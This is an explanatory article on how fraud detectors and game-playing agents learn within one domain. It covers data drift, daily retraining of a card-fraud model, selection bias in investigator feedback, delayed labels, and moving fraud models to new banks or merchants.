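# Domain-bounded adaptation: how fraud detectors and game agents learn within one setting, and what carries over to others

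## What it means to learn within one domain

Domain-bounded adaptation is learning that makes an AI system better at one kind of task but brings little or no gain at others. A card-fraud detector and a chess program are both examples, though they learn for opposite reasons.

A card-fraud detector receives a description of a payment, such as the amount, the merchant, the country and the card's recent history, and returns a score for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The columns of data and the question stay the same for years, but customers change their habits and thieves change their methods, so engineers have to retrain the model on recent data, in some cases every day. A chess program learns a game whose rules stay fixed, and a position that was winning a hundred years ago is still winning now. Only the program's skill changes, as it plays more games. Neither system learns to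 do the other's task, however long it trains on its own.

### Domains and the distance between them

A domain is the setting in which a system learns and works. It includes the system's inputs and outputs, any rules that govern the setting, and the distribution of the data, meaning how often each kind of input and answer occurs. Some writers define the term more narrowly. *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang) uses "domain" only for the inputs and their distribution, and calls the possible answers and their relation to the inputs the "task". *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a distribution of inputs plus a function that gives each input its label.

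Adaptation is any change in a system's behaviour that comes from new data or experience. A system generalises when it gives right answers on examples from the same domain that were not in its training data. Transfer occurs when training in one domain makes learning in another better or faster. Earlier training can also leave a system worse off in the new domain than if it had started from scratch, which is usually called negative transfer.

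Suppose a model has learned from one bank's card payments. The most similar test is next week's payments at the same bank. The columns, customers and task are the same, so success depends mostly on generalisation and a little on handling change over time. Another bank's payments are less similar. The columns may mean the same things, but the customers and the amount of fraud differ. Pereira, Bono and colleagues, in *Evaluating Transfer Learning Methods on Real-World Data Streams*, treat each financial institution as a separate domain, and the fraud rate across their four institutions ranged from about 0.01% to about 0.4%.

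Insurance claims are much further from card payments. The task is still to detect cheating, but a claim has a policy, a damage report and a repair bill instead of a merchant and a card. Engineers would have to rebuild the model's inputs before they could test it on claims. Chess is the furthest away. The fraud model has no way to receive a position or return a move, so its chess performance can't be measured.

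Subject matter is only a rough guide to these distances. Pan and Yang give the example of a model that locates a phone inside a building from WiFi signal strength. The model can lose accuracy in the same building when the phone is a different make or some time has passed.

### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

Most fraud detectors use supervised learning, training on past payments that are each labeled fraudulent or genuine. The training program runs each payment through the model, compares the score with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap. After many passes, the score approximates P(Y|X), the probability of the label Y (here, fraud) given the payment's features X. The bank then picks a threshold and blocks or reviews the payments that score above it.

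Two features of fraud make this harder. Pereira and colleagues explain that labels often depend on a customer's complaint or an analyst's review, and arrive several days to a few months after the payment, a gap called the label delay. Fraud is also rare, which makes accuracy a useless measure. At a fraud rate of 0.1%, a model that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer measures such as the share of frauds the model catches (recall) at a fixed rate of false alarms.

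Many game agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, give the example of an agent that finds out whether it has won or lost but never what the correct move would have been. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, usually a neural network. After each batch of games, the training program makes the policy more likely to choose actions that tended to come before a win. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it improves as the agent does.

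A game agent's own policy determines which positions it learns from. A beginner and a master reach very different positions, so the distribution of inputs also shifts in a game as the agent improves, even though the rules stay fixed. But the agent causes this shift itself, and it learns the result of every game as soon as the game ends, whereas a bank may wait weeks to learn whether a payment was genuine.

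### Three ways the data can change

Payments change in ways that call for different remedies. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, classifies shifts by which probability distribution changes. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not. In label shift, a change in class frequency, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not.

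Take a small bank with 1,000 payments in a month, of which 800 are in shops and 200 are online orders from abroad.

| | Shop payments | Frauds among them | Online payments | Frauds among them | Overall fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 800 | 4 (0.5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) | 2.4% |
| Covariate shift | 600 | 3 (0.5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) | 4.3% |
| Concept drift | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) | 6.0% |
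| Change in class frequency | 798 | 2 (0.25%) | 190 | 10 (5.3%) | 1.2% |

Covariate shift might come with the holiday season, when customers order more from abroad. Each kind of payment is as risky as before, so a model that estimated these risks correctly is still correct. It is least reliable on kinds of payment that were scarce in training. Concept drift might begin when thieves learn to clone cards and use them in shops. A shop payment that was almost certainly genuine last month now has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, although its features are the same. The old model will keep approving such payments until new labels arrive and someone retrains it. Class frequency would change if the police arrested half the thieves. There would be half as many frauds of each kind, and those that remained would look the same as before.

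The categories overlap. The holiday season raised the overall fraud rate although no payment became riskier. The arrests lowered the risk of an online payment from 10% to 5.3%, so strictly speaking P(Y|X) changed there too. But the odds of fraud halved for every kind of payment, so the ranking from most to least suspicious stayed the same. The bank has to recalibrate its scores or move its threshold, but the model doesn't have to learn a new pattern.

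In real data the kinds of drift are harder to separate. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) examined a public set of card transactions, using the earliest 60% for training and dividing the rest into four later periods. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had changed significantly, depending on the period, and the fraud rate varied between 3.1% and 4.3%. To look for concept drift, a change in the link between features and fraud, Ozechi trained a classifier to tell the training period from a later one. It was right 68% to 70% of the time from the features alone, and adding the fraud labels did not measurably improve it, as it should have if that link had changed. A supervised fraud model trained on the first period also kept its performance. But an unsupervised detector, which flags unusual payments without using labels, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 in F1 score, which combines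 recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Some of that fall may reflect the lower fraud rate, since rarer fraud tends to reduce precision.

In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) trained fraud detectors on the first 34 of 49 time steps in a record of Bitcoin transactions and tested them on the rest. After step 42, the fraud rate dropped from 11.6% to 0.3%, and detection failed almost completely. Maganti attributes this to the change in class frequency, because the overall distribution of features hardly moved. This is weak evidence, because frauds were so rare that they could change completely without shifting the overall distribution. In one of the late steps, only three of 960 transactions were fraudulent. Maganti also describes a drop in recall, the share of frauds caught, which a change in frequency cannot cause by itself. As frauds become rarer,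 a fixed detector that works from a transaction's features should lose precision, but it still catches the same share of frauds if they look the same. The frauds themselves had therefore probably changed as well.

Tables of transactions may be especially prone to concept drift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables. A payments table may not record whether a card number leaked last month, so two payments with identical rows can have different risks of fraud. With photographs, people tend to agree on the label, and most of the change is in the inputs.

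Retraining is not always the right response to apparent drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes data corruption, a technical fault that changes the recorded features but not the relation the model should learn. If monitoring covers only the error rate, data corruption can be indistinguishable from concept drift, and retraining then fits the model to the fault.

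### General methods and general systems

A learning method can work in many domains while each system it produces works in only one. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, DreamerV3. It trains three neural networks together: one predicts the outcomes of possible actions, one estimates how valuable those outcomes are, and one chooses the action. With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot control. In Minecraft, it learned to find diamonds from scratch, without human examples.

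That is strong evidence for a general method, but it doesn't show that the agent that found the diamonds could control a robot. Only the algorithm and its settings carried over from task to task, not the learned networks. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model across domains as a direction for future research. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by one method, but it also had a separate network for each game.

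Some agents are trained across many tasks. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2026) trained one agent, Newt, on 200 control tasks together, with language instructions. They found that it adapted rapidly to tasks it had not seen, so the trained agent itself carries something over to new tasks. They also describe their field as still dominated by training on single tasks or on fixed, previously recorded data.

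### How researchers measure transfer

The simplest measure of transfer is the zero-shot score, which is how well the system performs in the new domain before any training there. It shows what is usable on the first day, but not how fast the system will learn afterwards. Researchers measure that by training two copies on the same data from the new domain, one with earlier training and one from scratch. The difference in their performance is the gain from transfer. If the copy with earlier training does worse, the transfer is negative. Researchers can also measure how many labels or how much training time the earlier training saves in reaching a set level of performance.

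Each measure of transfer can mislead. Taylor and Stone define a transfer ratio as the extra reward an agent collects because of transfer, divided by the reward it would have collected without transfer. If the totals are 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, the ratio is 1.0. Adding a fixed bonus of 500 to both totals lowers the ratio to 0.5, even though neither agent plays differently. Time saved depends on the level of performance that the researcher picks as the target.

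Whether transfer saves time also depends on whether the earlier training is counted. An agent might need ten days to learn a game from scratch, but only four after eight days of training on a related game. Transfer then saves six days on the new game but adds two days to the total. Taylor and Stone found that most studies left out the earlier training, which is fair if the trained system already exists but misleading if someone has to build it for the purpose.

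The measures can also give conflicting results for the same system. Pereira and colleagues simulated the arrival of a new institution in their payments data, with labels delayed by four weeks. A network trained only on the other institutions' data was available at once and performed steadily. A network trained only on the new institution's payments had to wait for labels, but did better as soon as it had them and kept improving. A network trained on all the data did about as well as the local one. Data from the other institutions therefore helped in the first weeks but added little once local labels had arrived.

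### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from a source domain to a target domain. In its basic form, for a model h from some class of possible models:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ

The quantity d is the divergence between the two domains. It is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Estimating d requires no labels, so a bank can use raw payments. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target error rates for the model with the lowest combined error.

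Suppose the source error is 0.02, half the divergence is 0.10, and λ, the best joint model's combined error, is 0.03 (0.01 on the source and 0.02 on the target). The bound on h's target error is then 0.15, and the proof works as follows. On source data, h is wrong 2% of the time and the joint model 1%, so they disagree at most 3% of the time. Moving to the target can raise their disagreement by at most 10 percentage points, to 13%. The joint model is wrong on 2% of target inputs, so h is wrong on at most 15%.

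A target error of 15% would be dreadful for a fraud detector, since approving every payment produces an error below 1% at most banks' fraud rates. But 15% is only an upper bound. In this example, h's target error could be as low as 1%, which is lower than its source error. The three numbers don't determine where the true error lies between 1% and 15%.

Ozechi's card data suggest how wide the gap can be. If a classifier separates two equal-sized samples with 70% accuracy, the half-divergence is about 0.40 for any class of models rich enough to express that separation. The ceiling on error would then be above 40%, even though a supervised fraud model showed no significant loss on the same data. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample loosens the bound further, because the theorem adds a term for the uncertainty. Even for a very simple class of models (VC dimension 10, a standard measure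 of a class's flexibility) and 10,000 payments from each bank, that term is about 0.57 at 95% confidence.

For neural networks the problem is worse. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, computed four bounds of this general type on two image-recognition tasks. All four were above 1 and therefore uninformative, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation. They also stress that λ cannot be estimated directly without labels from the target domain, so anyone without them has to assume that λ is small.

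That assumption matters because when λ is large, no model in the class does well on both domains, so training on the source alone is unlikely to work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that similar inputs can't make up for missing labels either. For example, two new banks could have identical streams of payments, including a type of payment that the old bank never handled. These payments could all be genuine at one new bank and all fraudulent at the other. A model that has only the old bank's labels must treat both banks alike, so it will fail at one of them.

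The theorem covers yes-or-no classification, so it suits fraud detection better than game playing. In 2009, Taylor and Stone found very few theoretical results on transfer in reinforcement learning, and researchers relied on experiments instead.

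## A card-fraud detector that is retrained every day

Experiments on real payments show more about learning within one domain than a loose bound can. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues worked with the payment processor Worldline to describe how a fraud detector operates day to day and to test a better way of retraining it. They replayed more than 75 million past payments and simulated the investigators' daily checks. The fraud data is from 2013 to 2015, so the scores are dated, but researchers in 2026 are still working on the same problems, because labels arrive late and investigators can check only a few payments.

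### Five layers of control

A payment request first reaches the terminal, which checks the PIN, the balance, the spending limit and whether the card is active. For an online purchase, the terminal has a few milliseconds to respond. The request then goes through blocking rules, which investigators write by hand. The real rules are confidential, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give an invented example that denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the details of the request itself. They have to be very precise, because every payment they block by mistake turns away a genuine customer.

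The system authorises any payment that passes these checks. The remaining layers examine payments after authorisation, so they can only prevent further fraud on the same card. Scoring rules, also written by hand, might give a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made within an hour of one on another continent. The next layer, a classifier trained on labelled payments, gives its own score and is the only layer that learns from data. Finally, investigators look at the most suspicious payments, phone the cardholders and block any card that a thief has used.

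A payment request contains little more than the card, the merchant, the amount and the time. Before scoring it, the system adds features computed from the cardholder's history, such as average weekly spending, the usual number of payments per day and the location of recent purchases. A €400 payment may be ordinary for one customer and ten times the usual amount for another. These features let the system adapt to some changes without retraining. If a customer gradually spends more, the average rises too, and the same classifier stops treating €400 as unusual.

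The researchers used the card number to compute these features but hid it from the classifier, which could otherwise have memorised the cards that thieves had already used. Thieves often use a card several times, so memorising cards would have improved the classifier's results on the replayed data. But it would be useless in practice, because investigators block a card as soon as they find the first fraud.

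### Alerts, feedback and late labels

The larger of the two datasets covers 296 days between August 2014 and May 2015 and contains 54.8 million online payments by European cardholders, 0.24% of them fraudulent. That averages about 185,000 payments and 444 frauds a day. The researchers assumed, in agreement with Worldline, that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

The detector therefore has to pick 100 cards for investigators to check. Its main measure is card precision, the share of those cards that turn out to be compromised. At a card precision of 0.37, investigators find 37 compromised cards in 100 checks. On days when thieves used fewer than 100 cards, even a perfect detector would score below 1.

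Investigators label some payments the same day. They check all recent payments on a card, so one alert can lead to labels for several payments, including genuine ones. Labels for all other payments come later. Some customers dispute a payment after reading their statement, and the system counts a payment as genuine once enough time has passed without a dispute. A fraud that nobody notices therefore enters the training data labelled as genuine. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that all these late labels arrive after exactly 7 days, or 15 days in a second set of experiments.

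*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, an earlier paper by the same group from 2015, argued that feedback and late labels pose different learning problems. Feedback is recent, may be half fraud or more, and comes only from cards that the current model ranked near the top. Late labels are older and cover every payment, of which about one in 400 is fraudulent. A model trained on feedback learns to tell frauds from genuine payments that resemble them, while one trained on late labels mostly learns to tell frauds from ordinary shopping.

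### Two forests and an average

The 2017 system trains a separate model on each kind of label. Both are random forests, collections of decision trees that each sort a payment through a series of simple tests and estimate its probability of fraud. With a 7-day label delay, the daily cycle runs as follows:

1. Train one forest of 100 trees on the last 15 days of feedback.
2. Train another forest of 100 trees on eight days of late labels, which cover payments 7 to 14 days old.
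3. Score each of the next day's payments with both forests and average the two scores.
4. Send investigators the 100 cards with the highest-scoring payments.

If the feedback forest gives a payment 0.9 and the late-label forest gives it 0.6, its final score is their average, 0.75. A payment with scores of 0.95 and 0.3 gets 0.625 and ranks lower. Only 100 of about 185,000 payments can be checked, so a payment usually needs a high score from both forests to trigger an alert.

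Fraud is so rare that a tree trained on all the late labels would learn mostly about genuine payments. Each tree therefore receives all the frauds in its training set but only a random sample of the genuine payments, which balances the two classes. Different trees get different samples, so the forest still learns from many genuine payments.

The researchers couldn't find a practical weighting that worked better than equal weights. Giving more weight to whichever forest had performed better the day before didn't help. Even picking the best weight for each day in hindsight, which a live detector can't do, barely improved on a simple average. Those best weights averaged about 0.52.

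The system builds new forests every day and discards the old ones, so it follows recent fraud without building up knowledge of fraud in general. If thieves abandon a method and revive it two months later, the forests have to learn it again from new examples. The forests also learn only from Worldline's online payments, so they would need separate tests at another institution or on fraud that has moved to another payment channel.

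### What the combination achieved

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared the combined model with several alternatives. The pooled model is a single forest trained on a mix of feedback and late labels. The instant-label model is hypothetical and receives the correct label for every payment immediately. AUC, in the last column, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment.

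| Model, 2014–2015 data | Card precision, 7-day delay | Card precision, 15-day delay | AUC, 7-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Instant labels (hypothetical) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Pooled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Never updated | – | 0.23 | – |

With a 7-day delay, the combined model found 12 more compromised cards per 100 checks than the pooled model, although both used the same 15 days of data. The older data also gave better results, at 0.35 against 0.22. Pooling lets the late labels outweigh the feedback, because eight days of late labels cover about 1.5 million payments, while a week of feedback covers only the recent payments on 700 cards. In the combined model, feedback determines half of every score.

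Part of the gap may come from a feedback loop in the simulation. Each model chose its own alerts, so a model that found more fraud also received more examples of fraud the next day. The algorithms therefore did not have identical training data, and the table compares whole cycles of alerting and learning.

The feedback-only model had the worst AUC but the second-best card precision. It ranks ordinary payments poorly because it was trained on very few of them, but this matters little when investigators check only the top 100 cards. The hypothetical model with instant labels had the best AUC but found fewer compromised cards than the feedback-only model.

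To test the models under sudden change, the researchers joined pairs of non-consecutive months into ten short streams. After the join, card precision fell by 7.7% for the combined model and by 12.5% for the model trained only on late labels. These are relative losses, so a 7.7% loss would lower a score from 0.37 to about 0.34.

These figures reflect changes in both the kind and the amount of fraud, because a larger share of alerts are correct when there is more fraud to find. In one of the 2015 study's three joined streams, the share of correct alerts rose after the join for all four models retrained on a moving window. In the hardest stream, October 2013 followed by September 2014, it fell from 0.76 to 0.39 for the pooled model, but only from 0.79 to 0.59 for the combined one.

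### Where the gain comes from

The never-updated model in the table is a forest trained once on late labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues write that it outperformed the forest retrained daily on late labels, and they treat this as proof of concept drift. That must be a slip, because drift should make an old model worse, and in their own results the retrained forest did slightly better. In the 2014–2015 data, the never-updated model scored 0.23, the retrained one 0.24 and the combination 0.38. In the 2013 data, retraining helped more, with a score of 0.24 against 0.20 for the never-updated model.

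In 2014–2015, daily retraining on late labels found only about one more compromised card per 100 checks. The type and age of the labels mattered far more. The instant-label model found 31 compromised cards per 100 checks, seven more than the late-label model, which differed mainly in getting its labels 15 days later. A model trained on feedback alone found 36, even though the feedback covered a tiny share of payments.

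If a 15-day lag loses seven cards, a model that is months old should do much worse, yet it lost only one more. Perhaps much fraud comes in short bursts, with the same thieves using the same method for a few days. A label would then be very useful for about a week, and after that its exact age would matter little. Or fresh labels may be less valuable than they look, because the researchers left later frauds on the same card in the data, and a classifier might recognise such a card from its spending history even without its number.

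It is also unclear why feedback works so well, since it is both recent and concentrated on suspicious cases. The researchers could not separate the two effects because they didn't test a model on delayed feedback or freeze a feedback model. But the instant-label model did worse even though it had equally recent labels for every transaction, which suggests that the concentration on suspicious cases matters.

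Checking more cards each day also helps. In the 2013 data, when the researchers raised the number of daily checks from 100 to 300, the combined model's score rose from 0.40 to 0.48. The score is the number of compromised cards found divided by the most that anyone could have found with that many checks.

### Learning from cases that already looked suspicious

Investigators' feedback is subject to selection bias, because the model's own scores determine which payments they check. If thieves invent a method that scores low, the feedback forest gets no examples from which to learn to score it higher.

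The standard remedy is importance weighting, which gives more influence to examples that were unlikely to enter the training data:

w = P(checked) / P(checked | x, y)

Here x is the payment's features and y is its label. Suppose investigators check one payment in 1,000 overall. A suspicious payment with a 50% chance of being checked gets a weight of 0.002. An ordinary-looking payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of being checked gets a weight of 10, 5,000 times as much.

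In the 2014–2015 data, weighting lowered the feedback model's card precision from 0.32 to 0.26. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that the payments most likely to be checked are also the most likely to be fraudulent. Weighting therefore played down the examples that the model needed to rank the top 100 cards. Some of the loss may also come from the different kind of random forest they used for this test. Weighting did improve the model when they selected training payments at random from those above €500, so that selection depended only on a feature of the payment and not on suspicion of fraud.

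The danger is greater when there are no late labels to correct the bias. Insurers often learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud. Each claim had two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and the model had to learn how much each contributed:

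P(fraud) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂))

The true weights θ₁ and θ₂ were both 1, and the model started with estimates of 2 and 1. Claims with x₁ = x₂ = 1 always scored highest, so the insurer investigated that type 1,000 times. The fraud rate for these claims depends only on the sum of the weights, so the evidence can bring the estimated sum down from 3 to 2 but never corrects the initial gap of 1 between the estimates. They should settle near 1.5 and 0.5.

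The resulting model correctly assigns an 88% probability of fraud to every claim the insurer investigates, but its estimates for the other claims are wrong. For example, a claim with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 has a 73% probability of fraud, but the model estimates 62%. More investigations of the same kind can't fix these errors, and the insurer has no sign that anything is wrong.

Revelas and colleagues propose choosing which claims to check at random, in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud, so that suspicious claims are the most likely to be checked but others sometimes are too. In their simulation, the estimates then settled around the true weights. They haven't proved that this always works, and real fraud is much rarer than in the simulation and has far more than two characteristics.

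Worldline's late labels provide some protection. If a customer reports a fraud that both forests missed, it eventually reaches the late-label forest. This may be one reason the combined model did better than feedback alone. The protection is slow, however, and depends on customers noticing the fraud.

Random checks would be faster, but they would leave investigators less time to find fraud. In the 2015 study, the researchers reject a phase of exploratory checks as unacceptable in practice. Suppose investigators used 5 of their 100 daily checks on random payments. At a card precision of 0.37, they would find up to about two fewer compromised cards a day. With a fraud rate of 0.24%, the random checks would find a fraud roughly once every 83 days. Choosing payments at random in proportion to their scores would find fraud more often, but would still use checks that could have gone to the most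 suspicious cards.

### Decay that the label delay hides

Late labels cause a different problem from biased ones. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), performance estimates are out of date but otherwise sound if the delay depends on neither the model's decisions nor the labels. They become biased when the model's decision or the label affects which outcomes are observed. For example, a bank that automatically blocks a payment may never learn whether it was genuine.

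Out-of-date estimates can still be expensive. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) at Mastercard report that labels often arrive one to six months after the payment, far later than the 7 or 15 days in the Worldline experiments. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more for outcomes before evaluating a fraud model. At 185,000 payments a day, about 22 million payments would go through in 120 days. If the model failed at the start of that period, its measured performance could stay normal for months.

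Banks can monitor the payments and the scores in the meantime, but some failures don't show up in either. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four such monitors on loan data. Reversing up to 25% of the labels while leaving the features alone did not change any monitor's reading, because the monitors use only the features and the model's scores, and neither had changed. For the same reason, such monitors would miss a fraud method that produced payments with the same features as genuine ones.

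Many real failures do leave traces in the payments or in values computed from them. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi and colleagues report that on two datasets from a payment network, their system PRODEM detected failing fraud models before the labels arrived, and did so better than statistical tests and recent drift detectors. But no such system can detect a failure that leaves no trace in either the payments or the values computed from them.

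Deng (2026) proved a related limit in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* Until the labels arrive, a bank's records would look the same even if every payment it had approved automatically were fraudulent. The bank therefore cannot use old labels to guarantee today's fraud rate unless it assumes a limit on how fast fraud can change.

Deng proposes combining that assumption with random audits. Suppose a bank tolerates 1% fraud among automatically approved payments, and its audits show with high confidence that the rate was at most 0.6% when the audited payments were made. If the bank assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month, the upper bound is 0.9% after three months, and automation can continue. After five months the bound is 1.1%, which is more than the bank tolerates, so analysts have to review the payments themselves. The guarantee fails if fraud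 rises faster than assumed.

The guarantee requires a lot of human review. On a public dataset of card payments from Worldline and its academic partners, Deng's method approved or blocked only 67.4% of payments automatically, even when it assumed no drift. Analysts had to review 46.0% of payments, including audits of payments that the system would otherwise have handled alone. In the 2017 experiments, investigators checked 100 cards on a day with 185,000 payments. A processor of that size could not adopt Deng's method without a far larger staff or a much weaker guarantee.

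### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Worldline's daily schedule is passive adaptation, in which engineers retrain a model whether or not anything seems to have changed. The alternative is to retrain only when an alarm signals a change. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* recommends passive adaptation for gradual change, and alarms for abrupt shifts between stable periods.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs, using artificial data and records of network intrusions and loan defaults. Each model could be retrained only 5, 10 or 20 times. One policy spaced the retraining evenly. Another retrained the model when its recent error rate crossed a threshold, and a third did so when ADWIN, a statistical test, detected a change in the error rate.

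When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the simple schedule usually did better than the alarms. On the artificial data, its accuracy after an abrupt change was about 9 percentage points higher than with either alarm. After a gradual change, it was 9.8 points higher than with the error threshold and 16 points higher than with ADWIN. The error threshold often reacted to noise and used up its retrainings before the real change came, while ADWIN often missed gradual change. The alarms did better only when the data switched back and forth between two patterns, and the error threshold's lead of 4.1 points there was not statistically significant.

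The choice of policy hardly mattered when the model also made a small update after every example. Even a model that was never fully retrained then did as well as the others. That result is hard to apply to fraud, because Dasari assumed that every label arrives immediately. A card-fraud model can learn from a payment on the same day only if it is one of the few that investigators check.

None of Dasari's main experiments used fraud data. He considered IEEE-CIS, the public card data that Ozechi used, and found that 190 of the 428 features had shifted between its first and second halves. But the shift did not reliably make a fraud model worse, so the data were unsuitable for comparing retraining policies. Fraud was also so rare that the error rate was erratic, and ADWIN used up all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 set-ups.

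This is a warning for banks that plan to retrain when their features shift. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheque fraud, includes an alarm that would alert staff if a 30-day average of the model's performance fell by more than 5%, or if a statistical test showed a change in an important feature at p < 0.01. On a large stream of card payments, the feature test would set off the alarm almost constantly, since even trivial changes become statistically significant in big samples. The performance test is more relevant, but it can't be run until the labels arrive.

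Retraining after an alarm also has to wait for labels. Sadeghian and colleagues designed a policy that retrains only when a detector reports drift, accuracy has fallen and enough labels have arrived. With their default settings, labels take 800 cases to arrive, and the earliest possible retraining comes 2,690 cases after the estimated start of the drift. The new model must then pass a trial on a fifth of the traffic before it takes over. When retraining required few resources, policies that retrained frequently tended to do better on their 13 data streams, although the differences in rank were not significant. That supports Worldline's daily schedule, provided that each retraining finishes before the next is due. Dasari found that when a model took slightly longer to train and release than the interval between retrainings, it missed every other scheduled retraining.

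Even frequent retraining doesn't necessarily restore lost performance. Ozechi's unsupervised detector became less accurate over four successive periods of the IEEE-CIS data. Ozechi also trained a new detector on each period, and these had F1 scores 6% to 10% higher than the original's. In the last period, the best new detector scored 0.22, compared with 0.20 for the original.

Ozechi concludes that retraining slows the decay but doesn't stop it. The comparison is biased in favor of retraining, because some detectors were trained on data from after the periods they were tested on, which no bank could do. But every detector did worse in the last period than in the first, including the one trained on the last period, whose decline can't be due to old training data. Rarer fraud can't be the whole explanation either, because scores fell again in the last period although the fraud rate rose from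 3.1% to 3.8%. The later frauds probably looked more like ordinary payments. A detector that flags only unusual payments will miss such frauds no matter how often the bank retrains it.

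## Moving a fraud model to a bank or merchant it has not seen

Daily retraining requires a steady supply of labels. A bank that has just signed up with a fraud-prevention company has none, nor does a merchant that has just started taking card payments. They can use a model trained on other institutions' labelled payments, or start with a model trained on many unlabelled payments and adjust it with the first few labels they collect. Researchers have tested both approaches, and how well they work depends on how much the new bank or merchant differs from the institutions that supplied the data.

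### What ties a model to its institution

Engineers build a fraud model around particular columns, and the same column can mean different things at two institutions. An amount of 500 is a large purchase in euros but a small one in yen. Average weekly spending is less reliable at a bank that opened last month than at one with years of records. Some models also use a fixed list of merchants, which has no entry for a shop that only the new bank's customers use.

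Businesses also differ in how much payment history they have for each customer. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes three businesses served by the payments company Ant International. At AlipayHK, a digital wallet in Hong Kong, 99.5% of payments came with a record of the customer's earlier payments, and the average record had 126 entries. At a group of merchants labelled Merchant B, 77% of payments had no such record. A feature that compares a payment with the customer's habits would be useful at AlipayHK but blank for most payments at Merchant B.

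The fraud rate also differs between institutions, by a factor of 40 among those that Pereira and colleagues studied. Suppose some combination of features is 250 times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. At a fraud rate of 0.4%, a payment with that combination has a 50% chance of being fraudulent. At 0.01%, the chance is 2.4%. If a bank with the lower rate used a model trained at the higher rate without adjusting its scores, it would mostly get false alarms. To adjust the scores, the bank needs an estimate of its own fraud rate.

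Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIDENT-Seq* that institutions also define fraud differently. One business might count only chargebacks, payments that a bank reverses after a dispute, while another also counts fraud that banks report without a chargeback. The same payment can then get different labels, so P(Y|X) changes even if customers and thieves behave identically at both.

These problems matter more because a newcomer cannot label its own payments quickly. At Ant, about a third of the fraud labels for payments made in April and May 2026 took more than 30 days to arrive, and 6% took more than 90. An institution with 5 million payments in 41 weeks and a fraud rate of 0.01% also has only about 12 frauds a week.

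### A newcomer among four institutions

Pereira and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, ran the simulation described earlier, in which a new institution joins three others and waits four weeks for its labels. Each institution's data covered about 5 million card payments over 41 weeks, with 58 features per payment. In each of 64 experiments, the three established institutions supplied 16 weeks of data before the newcomer's first payments arrived. Every two weeks, the researchers retrained the models and tested them on the newcomer's next two weeks of payments.

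They measured recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At a fraud rate of 0.01%, even a model that caught every fraud would raise about 100 false alarms for each fraud it caught, far more than the investigators at Worldline could have checked.

The newcomer's first two weeks of labels were complete six weeks after it joined. The networks with local labels then took the lead, and each later update raised their recall by about 4 percentage points. Two weeks of payments contain about 25 frauds at the lowest of the four fraud rates and about 1,000 at the highest. Those first local labels therefore covered at most about 1,000 frauds, but they were more useful than about four months of labels from three other institutions.

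The researchers also tested whether the newcomer's unlabelled payments could make up for its lack of labels. They used DANN, which trains a network to detect fraud while hiding which institution a payment came from, to make it rely on patterns that all the institutions share. DANN ranked in the same group as the plain network trained on the other institutions, and every method that used local labels overtook it. As the theory of transfer suggests, similar inputs did not make up for missing labels.

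The experiments suggest that a company serving many banks could maintain one model instead of one for each, since the network trained on all four institutions' labels matched the local one. The company would still need labels from each new institution, and the time before those labels improve results can vary a lot. In one experiment, the networks with local labels took 12 weeks to outperform those without, twice the usual time.

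### Why borrowed models did better on public data

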